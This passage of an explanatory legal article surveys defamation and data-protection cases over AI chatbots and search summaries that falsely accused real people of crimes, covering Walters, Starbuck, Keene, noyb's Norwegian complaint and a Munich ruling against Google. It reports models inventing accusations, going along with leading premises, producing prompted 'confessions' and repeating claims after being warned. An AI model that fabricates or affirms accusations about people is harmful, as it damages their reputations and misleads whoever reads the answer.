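Riehl had many reasons to doubt the answer. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link to the complaint and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also warned of inaccurate output. According to Quinn Emanuel, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", had the real complaint to compare with the answer, and concluded within about ninety minutes that it was untrue.

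Walters sued in Georgia, in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first lawsuit of its kind. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The media-law blog Inforrm identifies three independent grounds:

- *Meaning.* A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer as stating actual facts about Walters.
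- *Fault.* Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice.
- *Damages.* He had no losses for which he could recover money, and he testified that he had suffered none.

Any one of these grounds would have defeated the claim, so the case does not establish that a company avoids liability whenever the person asking disbelieves the answer. The first ground also depended on unusual facts. A landlord who asks a chatbot about Reyes has no court file to compare with the answer and may never have caught a chatbot inventing things.

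The ruling on fault applies more widely. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a product it knew could invent facts. Cason rejected this and gave weight to expert evidence about OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman calls the lawsuit "bogus" but expects later cases to be expensive because the parties would have to argue over what the industry standards are and whether a company should have done better.

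A claim on the same facts would probably be hard to win in England too. Inforrm points out that a claimant there must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader did not believe the statement.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Gemma, the model at issue in Senator Blackburn's letters, invented sexual assault allegations and criminal records, along with news articles to support them.

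At least one of the questions assumed that Starbuck was guilty. When asked how many victims he had, Gemma answered that at least eight women had come forward. When asked whether he was in the Epstein files, Gemma replied that his name appeared in the flight logs of Jeffrey Epstein's jet. For most of the answers from mid-August 2025, Starbuck quotes Gemma's answer but not the user's question, so it is hard to tell how much the questions contributed.

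Google made the prompts an issue from the start. Its spokesman responded to the lawsuit by remarking that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading, as PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports. Google then asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, sets out its main arguments:

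- Starbuck had not identified who received the answers or in what circumstances.
- Google's disclaimers meant that no reasonable person would rely on the answers.
- He had not alleged facts that would show actual malice.
- He had not adequately alleged damages under the law of Tennessee, where he lives.

Starbuck relies on two apparent confessions generated by Google's AI. The first was that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The second was that there was a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google argued that the first was unreliable and that manipulative inputs had produced the second. Its argument about manipulation therefore concerned the second apparent confession, not the accusations themselves.

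Adams denied the motion in full on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour, so she would not assume that he had manipulated the AI. She found only that his prompts might have been fair and that the confessions might be true.

The confessions are weak evidence because chatbots can invent figures, including numbers of users and victims. Starbuck himself alleges that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, falsely reported that Google had apologised to him.

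Google also relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that Cason had ruled only after the parties had gathered evidence. Walters's claim had also survived an early motion to dismiss (Ballard Spahr, 2024), but he still lost. Adams added that claimants in Delaware do not have to prove that the recipient believed the statement. A user's disbelief might therefore matter less there than it did in Georgia, although it could still reduce the damages.

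Google does not contend that the 22 answers at issue are true, but Starbuck still has most of his case to prove:

- *Recipients.* Adams acknowledged that he might turn out to be the only person who received those answers. Two people told him about false claims they had got from Google's AI, but he has not named them.
- *Disclaimers.* The court does not yet know what warnings users saw.
- *Notice.* Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 answers, but the court has not seen the letters.
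- *Actual malice.* He needs clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible at Google knew the answers were false or were reckless about it.

### When the accusation appears in a search summary

James Keene's lawsuit concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He worked undercover for the FBI, and in *Black Bird*, the television series based on his story, he befriends a suspected serial killer in prison. The summary may have attributed the other man's sentence to Keene.

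A searcher types a few words, usually with no earlier conversation, so there is less room to blame the prompt. One of the searches Keene cites was a harmless question about his net worth. According to his complaint, Google replied that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth."

Google relied on its disclaimers here too, arguing in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the attached warnings, according to Mealey's in *Google* (2026). In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. He also treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice.

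Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the latest known step, an amended complaint of 14 October 2026. Keene alleges that he first complained to Google in May 2025, that Google privately apologised for an error by its AI, and that false summaries continued until late September 2026. The later summaries differed from the first. One described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and another reported a weapons conspiracy, although he denies ever having faced a gun charge. None of this has been proven, and Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

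Search summaries may also make harm easier to prove. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The overview's readers were potential customers rather than a journalist who had the court file. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company documents cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and claims at least $110 million in damages.

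### Who should answer for an induced statement

Companies have a good argument against liability when a user sets out to produce a falsehood, doesn't believe it and shows it to nobody, because nobody's opinion of the person it describes has changed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also asks how a company that controls neither the prompt nor the spontaneous output could know that a particular statement would be false.

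Someone could also manufacture a legal claim. Even if a primed model rarely produces an accusation against Reyes, a person who asks often enough will probably get one eventually. A screenshot of that answer would look the same as one from a model that produced the accusation every time. It would prove that the model can produce the accusation, but not that anyone else had seen it.

The argument for holding companies responsible is partly that they can foresee these errors, since they warn users that their chatbots make mistakes about people. They also choose how the model behaves when a question assumes guilt, and tests with false film scenes found large differences between models in how often they go along with the user. People also ask leading questions in good faith, often because they have heard a rumour.

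*Walters* suggests that general knowledge of this kind is not enough in an American court. A specific warning may be stronger evidence, which is why both Starbuck and Keene emphasise their complaints to Google. Quinn Emanuel cautions that courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, so a warning cannot establish fault for an answer given before it. But a chatbot produces a new answer each time, and an answer given after the warning may count as a new publication. Starbuck had made a similar argument against Meta, but the parties settled in August 2025 before a court ruled on it.

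Claimants often have to question the chatbot themselves to learn what it tells other people. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, a person's consent to a defamatory publication is a defence, but honestly asking what the defamer has been saying does not count as consent. By that standard, Reyes could ask a chatbot about herself without losing her claim. A thousand attempts to provoke an accusation would be harder to call an honest inquiry. In either case, she would need to show that someone else received a similar answer.

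Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. The company's logs might contain other users' questions and the answers they got, and a controlled test could compare the claimant's wording with a neutral question. The leading prompt would be a weak defence if the neutral question produced the accusation nearly as often, but the company's position would be much stronger if the accusation appeared only after an elaborate prompt that no ordinary user would write.

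American law may also give companies immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that others provide, and Quinn Emanuel considers it unsettled whether the protection covers a chatbot's output. A company might have a better argument if the user had typed the accusation and the chatbot repeated it, but in the embezzler chat the claim about Reyes would come from the model. Adams did not consider a Section 230 argument in Starbuck's case.

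### Users who republish an answer or ask for a smear

A user who posts a chatbot's accusation can be liable for the post, whether or not the company is liable too. Quinn Emanuel notes that the chat is unusually good evidence, because it records what the user asked, what the chatbot answered and sometimes what the user did next. Riehl did not publish the false claim about Walters. If he had published it after concluding that it was untrue, the chat record would have counted heavily against him.

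Suppose three users post that Reyes embezzled money:

- One asked a neutral question after the embezzler chat and believed the answer. Since Reyes is a private person, a court would probably ask whether the user took reasonable care, for example by checking court records.
- Another asked, "When was she charged?" because of a rumour. The question shows that the user already suspected her, but not that the user knew the rumour was false.
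- The last asked for a convincing news report of a crime that the user knew had never happened. The prompt is evidence of deliberate falsehood, which would satisfy even the actual malice standard.

In the last case, the chatbot's answer misled nobody at first, because its only reader had asked it to lie. The harm came when the user posted the answer, so the user is the obvious defendant. Reyes might also argue that the company should have built the chatbot to refuse, but no known judgment has decided that question.

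Repeating a chatbot's warning might not protect someone who republishes its answer. Under OpenAI's terms at the time of Riehl's request, users had to verify output and take responsibility for what they published. A user who had accepted such terms would find it hard to claim they didn't know the output could be wrong.

### Correction and erasure in Europe

People in the European Union can also use data protection law, which concerns accuracy rather than reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. It also gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. Someone seeking a correction doesn't have to prove actual malice or financial loss, or that anybody believed the claim.

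In March 2025 the privacy group noyb used this route in a complaint to the data protection authority in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, and it included correct details about his home town and children. The question was neutral, so the case shows no sign of priming. The complaint asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model.

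The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a falsely accused care home would have to rely on a different law. Two related publishing companies in Munich relied on German law protecting a company's reputation. Someone had searched Google for one company's name and "Betrugsmasche", German for a type of scam. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and falsely linked the publishers to dubious businesses.

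The search was leading, but Google's autocomplete had helped to word it by suggesting "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") after the company's name. On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault.

Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so was responsible only after learning of an obvious violation. The judges disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They treated the opening "Yes" as one sign that the statement was Google's own. On that reasoning, a company is in a worse legal position when its AI's answer confirms a user's premise. Google plans to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits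 character assassination* (2026).

### Why a correction may not last

A newspaper can correct a stored article, but a chatbot's model computes each answer from its weights and the prompt, so deleting the conversation in which it accused Reyes leaves the model unchanged. If the earlier talk about embezzlers caused the accusation, the weights may contain no false record about her to correct. Another user could have a similar conversation the next day and get the same accusation or a different one.

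The court cases contain possible examples of this, though none of them isolates the cause. The Munich publishers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February 2026 and allege that a similar summary appeared on 10 February. The accusation in Google's summaries of Keene allegedly changed from murder to drug dealing. When a user challenged Gemma about Starbuck, it withdrew an accusation of sexual abuse but then, in the same reply, attributed other allegations to the same invented women.

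A company can also miss the problem if it tests a correction only with neutral questions. Suppose a chatbot accuses Reyes in 0.2% of answers to a neutral question and 1.4% of answers after the embezzler chat. If the company asked the neutral question 100 times, it would have an 82% chance of seeing no accusation (0.998^100). If it asked 100 times after the embezzler chat, the chance would be 24%. A regulator checking a correction should therefore require tests with primed conversations, repeated whenever the company changes the model.

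Erasure can remove true statements along with false ones, as a name filter does. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI could not correct the date and could only block all information about the person.
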